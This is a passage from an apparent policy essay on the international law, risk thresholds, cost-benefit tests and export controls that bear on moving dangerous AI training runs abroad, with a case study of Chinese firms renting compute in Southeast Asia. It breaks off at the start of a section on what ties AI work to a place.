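Under the Articles, a grant alone doesn't make a government responsible for what the recipient does. But the United States has treated its funding of dangerous pathogen research as a reason to act. In his executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump told federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, in other "countries of concern", and in any country whose oversight does not meet American standards. Such research can make pathogens deadlier or easier to spread. The order also suspended federal funding for it at home until the government had a stricter policy.

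American research money had earlier reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit. In January 2023, the US health department's inspector general found that neither EcoHealth nor the National Institutes of Health had monitored the grants effectively, and that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from the institute. The 2025 order requires grant recipients to certify that they don't take part in or fund research abroad that breaches it. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

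The order's stated purpose was to protect Americans. It accepts no liability towards foreigners and offers no compensation to people near a foreign laboratory. But it treats funding as a choice the government must justify, even though someone else does the work. Under the same principle, a government that banned a dangerous AI experiment at home could not fund it under weaker oversight abroad.

Withdrawing funding does not always make the research safer. If another funder takes over, the first government loses the right to demand records and set conditions. A state that still has influence over a project may do more good by paying for inspectors and suspending the rest of the grant until the site meets its standards.

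The Trump administration did not apply the same test to AI exports. It set out to promote them, although it attached security conditions to chips for the Gulf.

### Who pays after an accident

A state can do everything the law requires, and an accident on its territory can still harm people abroad. In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted non-binding principles for this situation, which the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces. Under these principles, the state of origin should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the state should also set up an industry-wide fund. If these sources don't cover the damage, it should make sure more money is available. Suppose an accident causes €500 million in damage. If insurance pays €200 million,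 the operator €50 million and the industry fund €100 million, the state should make sure the remaining €150 million is available.

According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the operator's liability doesn't relieve the state of its own duties of prevention. The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident happens. In a rented data centre, that would probably be the developer, not the building's owner. Once the weights are public, it would be whoever runs the copy, who may be anonymous or have no money.

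The principles have the same limits as the Commission's articles on prevention, including the condition that harm must come through physical consequences. They also cover only damage outside the state of origin, so if the host is the only state of origin, its residents are not covered. A sending state that keeps jurisdiction or control could also count as a state of origin, and the host's residents might then have a claim to compensation under the sender's arrangements.

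Like the articles on prevention, the principles call for foreign victims to have equal access to remedies, but it can be hard to decide where a claim against a multinational company belongs. D'Amato and Engel note that after the Bhopal disaster, a federal court in New York dismissed the victims' claims against Union Carbide because it considered India the more suitable place for the case. The Indian government's broad legal immunity was an obstacle to suits against it for poor regulation.

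The Commission found that states had themselves accepted liability essentially only for activities in outer space. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object, procures the launch or provides the site is liable without fault for damage the object causes on the ground, so a state that buys a launch from another country is still liable. An equivalent rule for AI would make a state that commissions a dangerous training run abroad liable together with the host, without the need to prove complicity. Governments accepted the space rule when they ran almost all launches themselves, and they may be less willing to accept liability for damage caused by private AI companies.

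A global compensation scheme could help people whose own courts and insurance markets are weak. Tran outlines one that would combine liability without fault, common funds and international risk-sharing, but deliberately does not design an institution. One model is the no-fault scheme for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which covered people even in conflict zones. Another is the Paris Convention, which provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. These sums total €1.5 billion, so an accident causing €10 billion in damage would leave 85% of the loss uncovered unless someone added more.

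Tran describes several practical obstacles. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how much cover to require. Countries with little capital could not afford to join if the minimum were high, but if each country set its own, victims' protection would depend on where the operator was based. A country with almost no AI industry might also object to paying for accidents in another country's much larger industry.

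Choosing who should be liable would be difficult, because several companies may build, adapt and run one system. A nuclear operator owns a large plant, whereas the company that deploys an AI system may be a small start-up in a poor country. Some harms, such as the effects of biased systems, build up slowly and have no single cause. Public money could also encourage recklessness if developers kept the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder, because each has reasons to conceal information and avoid costs the other might not bear.

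Two governments can avoid some of these obstacles by agreeing on compensation for a single project. The 2006 principles encourage such agreements. The sending state and the host know who will operate the site and can require insurance before work begins. They could also agree that the sending state will cover losses above the insured amount and that victims in any country can claim directly.

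## How much risk and how much cost should limit a transfer

Insurance and compensation determine who pays after an accident, but not how likely an accident may be before a government must refuse the transfer, or how much the government must spend to reduce that likelihood. Philosophers, lawyers and safety regulators have developed several limits, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training run.

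### The same standard abroad as at home

Under a parity test, a state may not support an activity abroad with weaker protections than it requires at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a version of this rule for radioactive releases, under which policies protecting people across the border "should not be less stringent" than those protecting people in the country of release. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) describes a similar rule for future generations, who should face no more risk from a nuclear waste repository than would be acceptable today.

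The test's main advantage is that nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. If the sending state's domestic rules require outside testers, strict limits on who can copy the weights, and a rehearsed shutdown, an inspector can check whether the foreign site has them too. The sending state would have little basis for calling these requirements unreasonable, since it chose them itself.

However, equal rules don't always produce equal risk. Guards who are adequate in a quiet country may not be where foreign spies are active. Equal risk matters more to the people exposed, but a government that aims for it has to estimate probabilities again. A practical compromise would start from the home rules and add protections wherever the new site is known to be more dangerous.

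Poorer countries may object that another country's rules don't suit them. The Rio Declaration warns that some countries' environmental standards may impose unwarranted costs on others, particularly developing ones. This is a good objection to making a country adopt all of another's rules, but poverty is no reason to accept weaker protection for model weights.

The hardest case for parity is a sending state that has no standard. Because US federal law requires no permission for a training run, an American-backed run abroad without permission would pass a parity test. Arbitrators dealt with a similar problem in 1872, when they ruled on a US complaint that Britain had let a British shipyard build the *Alabama*, a warship for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted diligence in proportion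 to what was at stake. The tribunal seems to have preferred the American definition, according to the International Law Commission, and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. A parity test needs the same correction, so that the home standard is a minimum and a state cannot use its own inadequate laws as an excuse.

### Risks that countries impose on each other

Tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, offers a different comparison. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was greater in degree than the risks they imposed in return, and different in order. He called such risks nonreciprocal. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner is liable for a collision unless someone was negligent. People in the houses below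 pose no danger to the aircraft, so an aircraft's owner must compensate anyone it falls on. The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on what the neighbours are doing. In an English case, water from a new reservoir flooded a nearby coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay. Fletcher thinks the owner would have won in textile country, where many mills had reservoirs and each owner exposed the others to flooding.

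Suppose two countries with large AI industries each impose 2 units of expected harm a year on the other and 2 units on a third country that trains no large models. If an ordinary accident happens, the two AI powers have no claim against each other, but the third country has a claim because it bears 4 units and imposes none. One of the AI powers could try to weaken this claim by moving its training run to the third country, which would then seem to endanger others as well. To prevent this, the test has to attribute the risk to whoever commissions the run and profits from it, wherever the chips are.

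Victims can't use Fletcher's test to stop an activity, because he treats compensation as a substitute for equal security and accepts that society may often need an unequal distribution of risk. Compensation works for a crashed aircraft, but it works badly for a catastrophe that kills the victims or bankrupts the party that owes them money.

A more basic problem with the reciprocity test is that dangerous conduct counts as reciprocal if enough people do it. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd, 2003) illustrates this with speeding on Californian freeways. If the two AI powers both doubled the risk they imposed on each other, from 2 units to 4, neither would gain a claim. The test therefore can't detect a race in which both sides become more reckless at the same rate.

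Hurd also argues that Fletcher's reasoning makes the injury itself irrelevant. The unfair advantage is the benefit people get from an activity that makes others less secure, and it exists before anything goes wrong. By that logic, people who impose nonreciprocal risks should pay a tax on the risk instead of damages for the harm. Hurd intends this as an objection, since tort law compensates only actual harm. For AI, however, such a tax is rather attractive, because yearly payments to exposed countries would arrive before a catastrophe, when the money could still pay for defences.

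Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, concludes that nonreciprocity matters less than how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. An air ambulance, for example, endangers people on the ground who pose no danger to it, but they are also the people it rescues. In most cases of offloading, both considerations favour the people exposed, because the developer can choose its site and safeguards, while people in third states can do little to avoid the danger and receive a small share of the profits.

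A stronger version of the reciprocity test covers whether anyone may impose the risk at all. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He considers five rules in turn:

1. The total benefit must outweigh the risk. This would let a company endanger one person for another's profit.
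2. The exposed person's own benefit must outweigh the risk. This would stop almost all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey.
3. The second rule must hold, or several people must run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits the exposed person. This allows traffic, but it doesn't let people exchange different risks, as when two towns each live beside a factory that makes what the other town uses.
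4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A society could satisfy this by giving all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside that society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that the exposed person gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson adopts the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. Under this rule, a country with no AI industry could fairly bear some risk from other countries' training runs if it received a fair share of what those runs produced. Cheap access to a chatbot might satisfy the fourth rule, but it would probably not satisfy the fifth if other countries kept most of the income and made all the decisions.

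The rule leaves open how to measure a fair share. It also permits a lot of danger if everyone benefits enough, because fairness between countries does not keep the total danger low. If every country received an equal share of very large gains from AI and ran an equal 1% chance of disaster each year, people might judge the arrangement to be in their interest in any single year. Over 50 years, however, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

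### The balance of interests in the 2001 Articles

The Articles on Prevention define which risks trigger a state's duties and list the factors that the states involved should weigh, but they set no maximum risk.

Article 2 defines risk by both the probability and the size of the harm, so a low probability of disaster counts as well as a high probability of significant harm. The definition's main strength is that a government can't ignore a possible catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The International Law Commission leaves out a very low probability of merely significant harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. If the Articles cover software at all, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a training run would kill 100,000 people abroad would surely count, but the same chance of a foreign website going down for an hour would not.

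Once a risk counts, the states concerned look for a fair balance of interests. Article 10, in the text published as Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), names these factors:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent, reduce or repair the harm
- how important the activity is to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to others
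- the risk to the environment, and the means of preventing or repairing damage to it
- how much each side is prepared to pay towards prevention
- whether the activity is still viable after paying for prevention, and whether it could happen elsewhere, in another way or not at all
- the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities, along with regional and international practice

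The Commission gives no factor priority, because the importance of each varies from case to case. This lets states take local facts into account, but two governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about the result. Comparing one state's benefits with another's harm resembles the first rule on Hansson's list and has the weakness he found in it. The last factor could hurt a country that has no AI rules because it has no AI industry, since the state of origin might argue that the country was demanding more from others than from itself.

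The reference to carrying out the activity elsewhere is the most troubling part for offloading. Suppose a country plans a hazardous plant near its border and the neighbour objects. Moving the plant to an empty region of the same country may be an excellent solution. But the two governments could also agree to send it to a third country, which has no part in their talks because the original plan did not endanger it. That agreement may be fair to both governments but unfair to the people who live near the new site. The new host's neighbours can demand talks of their own, but its residents usually can't, because the Articles, like the Commission's principles on compensation, count only harm outside the state of origin.

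If the hazard is global, the move does not even help the neighbour that complained, unless the new site is safer.

### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

None of these tests sets an upper limit on risk. A fixed limit would bar a state from hosting, funding or supplying any activity whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe exceeded a set number, whatever the benefit. For example, the limit might be 1 in 10,000 for an event that kills at least 100,000 people.

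The best argument for a ceiling is that averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Hansson contrasts these with road accidents. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. But a government that follows expected values could still suffer a nuclear war or an ecological disaster that threatens human life, and no number of other good decisions could make up for it.

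The right ceiling is difficult to set. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for acceptable lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are rare. He adds that people do accept these levels, but that this doesn't prove they should. The figures also describe the risk to each person, so they are hard to apply to catastrophes. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that 100,000 people die amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, this adds about 1 in 80 million to each person's yearly risk, or 1 in a million over a life of 80 years. A training run that dangerous would therefore meet even the stricter of the two common limits, so a ceiling has to apply to the catastrophe itself.

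Any particular ceiling on risk will look arbitrary. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights has no minimum size for a harm to count, and so can't easily set a minimum probability either. A ceiling is partly a convention, like a speed limit. Inspectors need a specific number, even though a risk of 1 in 9,000 is hardly worse than one of 1 in 10,000.

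Small risks also add up. If ten countries each host a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. States would therefore have to share a single limit on total risk and divide it among themselves, and a sending state would have a reason to count its run against the host's share.

The hardest counterexample to a risk ceiling is a project whose benefits far exceed its expected harm. Suppose an AI system has a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 of killing 100,000 people, or 20 expected deaths a year, and would prevent 10,000 deaths a year from disease. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that developers are likely to exaggerate such benefits, and that a safer design may be available if people wait. But if the figures are right and no safer design exists, the ceiling leads to thousands more deaths a year. An exception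 seems reasonable at least where the project makes a catastrophe less likely, for example by helping to stop a pandemic.

The ceiling has to apply to runs at home as well as to transfers. If a run carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 at home and 1 in 5,000 at a better site abroad, a ceiling below 1 in 5,000 that covered only transfers would block the move and leave the more dangerous run in place.

### What a safeguard is worth

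Most disputes over a transfer will concern the price of making it safer. Suppose a safeguard, such as better isolation of the data centre, cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths fall from 100 a year to 10, so the safeguard saves 90 lives a year on average.

Economists often value preventing a death by looking at what people will pay to reduce their own risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. People with lower incomes can pay less, so the figure is lower in poorer countries. A safeguard that prevents 90 expected deaths a year is worth $900 million a year at $10 million a life, but $90 million at $1 million a life, a figure tied to a poorer host's income.

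If the safeguard costs $300 million a year, it is well worth the money under the first figure but not under the second. For each calculation, the table adds the safeguard's cost to the value placed on the remaining deaths.

| Run | Value of a life | Expected deaths a year | Cost of safeguard | Value of deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, with safeguard | $10 million | 10 | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |
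| Abroad, without safeguard | $1 million | 100 | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Abroad, without safeguard | $10 million | 100 | None | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Abroad, with safeguard | $10 million | 10 | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |

If lives in the host jurisdiction are valued at its lower figure, the transfer appears to save $300 million a year, although ten times as many people are expected to die. If every life is valued at $10 million, moving the run without the safeguard costs $600 million more than keeping it at home, and moving it with the safeguard saves nothing. The whole apparent gain comes from valuing foreign lives at a tenth of domestic ones, much as the World Bank memo did by using wages.

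There is a serious case for a poor host government using the lower figure in its own budget, but it does not justify a foreign developer skipping a safeguard and keeping the money. A government that spends $300 million on a safeguard that saves 90 lives may have to close clinics that would have saved more. If it can prevent a death for $100,000 through vaccination, the same money would save 3,000 people, and its citizens might well prefer that. If the developer offered the $300 million to the host for vaccines instead of keeping it, the host would have a real choice to make, at least about risks to its own people.

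The host's income is also the wrong measure if most victims live elsewhere. Suppose only a tenth of them live in the host state and the rest live in countries where each life is valued at $10 million. The safeguard then saves 9 lives valued at $1 million each and 81 valued at $10 million each, a total of $819 million, so it is clearly worth buying. If the other victims were also poor, the safeguard's calculated value would fall again. An analyst could therefore make it look wasteful by predicting that the accident would mainly kill poor people, which would not be possible if every life were valued at the same figure.

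British workplace safety law has long used a stricter test, which courts trace to a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory. The law doesn't set a multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. If the multiple were ten, the developer would have to spend up to $9 billion a year on the safeguard at $10 million a life and up to $900 million at $1 million, so the $300 million safeguard would be compulsory at either value. If the multiple were three, the limit at $1 million a life would be $270 million, and the developer could skip the safeguard. The value placed on a life therefore matters less under this test, but it can still determine whether a safeguard is required.

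A cost test also works better with a ceiling on risk, because it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a second safeguard would cut the annual chance of 100,000 deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would save 9 expected lives a year, worth $90 million at the higher figure of $10 million per life. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, the developer could refuse it even if the test required spending up to ten times the value of the lives saved. The developer would have met the cost test, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining 1 in 10,000 chance was too high.

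The International Law Commission starts from the principle that the operator or the state of origin pays for prevention. States at risk may pay for protection beyond what they are owed. The Commission also thinks prevention should not cost so much that the activity is no longer viable. That limit is sensible for a useful factory with a moderate risk, but if a project could cause a catastrophe, being unable to afford adequate safety is a good reason to stop it.

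Shue offers two principles for environmental costs that also apply here. First, a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should later carry a larger burden, at least enough to cancel the advantage. Second, when several parties contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. To show why equal rates can be unfair, he imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900. If each pays a third of its income, the poorest is left with $600, less than the $750 needed to survive.

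Under both principles, a rich sending state should pay for safeguards in a poor host. The principles have different implications in the Gulf, where the host can easily afford to contribute. There, the sending state's stronger reason to pay is that it brought the danger, though a host that actively sought the project shares that responsibility.

### How uncertain the estimates are

The 1 in 1,000 figure was invented, and nobody has a reliable one to replace it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI specialists was 3%. After the two groups had debated for months, the specialists' estimate was still about eight times higher.

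Survey estimates of the risk are also inconsistent. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, another research group, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question covered only cases in which humans can't control AI systems, even though a narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as any evidence did. The estimates also cover all AI development over decades, so they don't measure how much danger one training run adds or how much moving it abroad would change that danger.

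Even when experts give a precise estimate of a risk, they may be wrong, and Hansson points out that for everyone else this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose experts estimate the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

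Uncertainty about the risk affects the cost calculation more than the value placed on a life does. If the risk without the safeguard could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the safeguard removes nine-tenths of it, then at $10 million a life the safeguard is worth between $9 billion and $9 million a year. That is a thousandfold range, whereas valuing a life at $1 million instead of $10 million changes the answer tenfold. A government can nearly always find a defensible estimate that supports the transfer it wants, so it should publish the whole range and say which end its decision relies on.

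### Why rules count calculations instead

Regulators can't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but before a training run begins they can estimate how much computation it will need. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, and they need many chips, which are hard to hide. Several rules therefore use a compute threshold, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used to modify the model later. Neither law forbids larger training runs, but one draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long each amount would take if every chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for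 an advanced AI chip of 2023.

| Threshold | With 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | About 29 days | About 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | About 10 months | About 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | About 8 years | About 29 days |

The draft treaty's limit would affect many organisations with modest chip clusters, while California's law affects only the few with very large ones.

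A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities. A specialised biology model may be dangerous at a scale far below any of these thresholds, and a model can become more capable after training if its user lets it compute for longer before it answers. Conversely, a very large training run may produce a harmless model.

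The International Law Commission foresaw this kind of problem when it decided not to attach a list of hazardous activities to its Articles. It thought that technology would quickly make a list outdated, and that the risk of most activities depends mainly on the particular use, the setting and how people carry out the work. The EU partly addresses the problem by letting the European Commission add models below the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it is safe.

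Developers could also split a training run between countries. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one country and another 6 × 10²⁵ in a second, neither part reaches 10²⁶, but the total exceeds it. Regulators have to count all the training a model has received, in every country, so they need records from abroad.

For transfers, the most important gap in a compute threshold is that it ignores where a training run takes place. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts equally at a guarded site with independent inspectors and at one where nobody is watching. A threshold can help officials choose which transfers to examine, but it doesn't measure whether the move makes an accident more likely.

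## Whether strict rules drive AI work abroad

A strict limit on training runs protects nobody if every developer it affects trains somewhere else. Some opponents of strict AI rules go further and say that a country might as well host the work and keep the jobs. This argument from leakage relies on the factual premise that strict rules move dangerous work to places that are no safer, and on the moral premise that a state may do something dangerous if others would do it anyway.

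### How much leakage would defeat a rule

A safety rule can greatly reduce expected harm even if some AI work moves abroad. Suppose ten developers each plan a training run that carries 1 unit of expected global harm, or 10 units in total. The rule cuts the harm from each run that stays to 0.2 units, but each run that leaves causes 2 units because the foreign site is less well supervised. If one developer leaves, the total falls to 3.8 units. If four leave, it is 9.2, and if five leave, it rises to 11, which is worse than having no rule.

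In general, the rule reduces harm as long as the share of runs that move abroad is below (1 − r)/(k − r). Here r is the fraction of a run's original harm that remains under the rule, and k, as before, is the factor by which moving abroad multiplies that original harm.

| Harm of a run that leaves (k) | Largest share that can leave if the rule removes 80% of the harm | Largest share if it removes 30% |
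|---|---|---|
| 1 (as dangerous as before) | Any share | Any share |
| 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 3 | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 7% |

Leakage is therefore a better objection to a weak rule that burdens developers than to a strong one. If foreign sites are no worse than the home site was before the rule, leakage may make the rule useless but not harmful.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The best-documented case of AI training moving across borders began with American export controls. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared able to rent time on them lawfully. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly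 ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips.

The trade grew after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They typically leased the centres from non-Chinese owners. A data centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice", because training a leading model takes the best chips and the arrangement was legal. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, still trained in China. Chinese rules against moving private data abroad also kept some work in China, such as adapting a model to a local client's records.

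The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Business Standard reports that the institute expected the share to reach a third a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the amounts behind these shares as the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. Smuggled chips supplied another fifth of the 2026 total, according to the institute's figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

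ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share somewhat lower, at a fifth. For compute that can train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. These figures are rough, since the newsletter estimated in April that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. It also found that, of the overseas compute the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, about 94% is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

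### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau says such compute could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A separate licence requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they report their shipments.

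The threshold for rented compute is roughly 750 H100s. At the rate used earlier for an advanced chip, a cluster that size would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule allows modest projects but not frontier training. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among linked data centres. The rule also applies to chips already delivered if the operator later rents them to a covered company.

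The bureau issued guidance on 1 December. Some operators that already provided such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA, and officials will decide case by case.

It is unclear whether the United States could have acted sooner. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing ones were insufficient. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered these rentals. If so, American officials had the power to close a route they knew about and left it open for about 18 months after withdrawing the 2025 diffusion rule. That would bring the case much closer to offloading than to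 circumvention, though American officials were worried about Chinese use of the models rather than an accident in Johor.

Reports of delays followed within days. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one person told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027.

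These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the rule can't explain the whole delay. GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, and one source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that those defences mainly slow the refinement of existing models, while a loss of compute would mainly slow the large training runs needed for new flagship models.

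Developers are already looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, although the restriction on rented compute applies worldwide. A consultant quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. As first issued, the rule did not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent one in Virginia, as ChinaTalk pointed out. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

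Malaysia bears some of the cost. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In CIMB Bank's worst-case scenario, six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points, a small loss for an economy that was growing at 5.5%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has spare computing capacity.

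Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Malaysia had reason to cooperate, because the bureau threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. American rules had helped create the Malaysian rental business, and a change in those rules could now shrink it. Other countries that want to host displaced AI work face the same risk.

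### A shortage of chips

The case shows that large training runs can move when developers have a strong enough reason. But the Chinese companies were escaping a shortage of chips, not safety rules. They also wanted to move far more than they did. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the bureau returned the applications without acting on them. The bureau had made clear in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies anywhere needed a licence for advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

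A chip shortage gives a developer much more reason to move abroad than most safety rules would, because a developer without chips can't train at all, while a safety rule usually adds expense or delay. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the rule adds $20 million (4%) in testing. The developer could easily lose more than that by moving, through new contracts, a delayed start and staff who refuse to go. A rule that bans the training run is the exception, since it leaves the developer with no lawful way to train at home.

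### Evidence of flight from safety rules

The evidence that safety rules drive developers away consists mostly of warnings. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI was an American company that did not depend on Europe to train its models, so leaving would have meant withdrawing ChatGPT from European customers. A company that makes such a threat benefits if legislators believe it, so the threat alone is weak evidence of what the company would do.

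Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compares AI with offshore finance to argue that strict rules drive AI work abroad. He imagines a company that wants to sell election misinformation its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, runs it in a rented data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He also mentions shipping, where owners register vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, taxes and working conditions. If owners can do this with enormous ships that anyone can track, he argues, software will be even harder to control.

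The comparison fits the misuse of small models well but frontier training less well. A shipowner can change flags by filing papers while the ship carries on as before, but a developer that leaves a jurisdiction has to find thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. Nussbaum acknowledges that the most effective systems of 2023 were large, expensive and mostly held by companies with a lot to lose, but expected them to become smaller and spread.

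In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) rejects the claim that countries must give up safety rules to stay competitive. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Even if investment does flow there, the rules may not be the cause, since investors also go where customers are rich. Abiri adds that lax rules give a country only a brief lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

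Much of the research on whether rules drive business away concerns pollution. Abiri cites a 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This counts against the idea that strict rules usually drive out an industry. But some companies can still move even when the average effect is small, as Asarco did with its Mexican smelter.

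The pollution findings are also a poor guide to bans. Most environmental rules make production somewhat more expensive rather than forbid it, so they are closer to a testing requirement for AI. A government that forbids a training run should expect more leakage than these studies suggest, and it also has the most to fear from the run going ahead elsewhere.

### What ties AI work to a place

How easily AI work can move depends largely on its scale.

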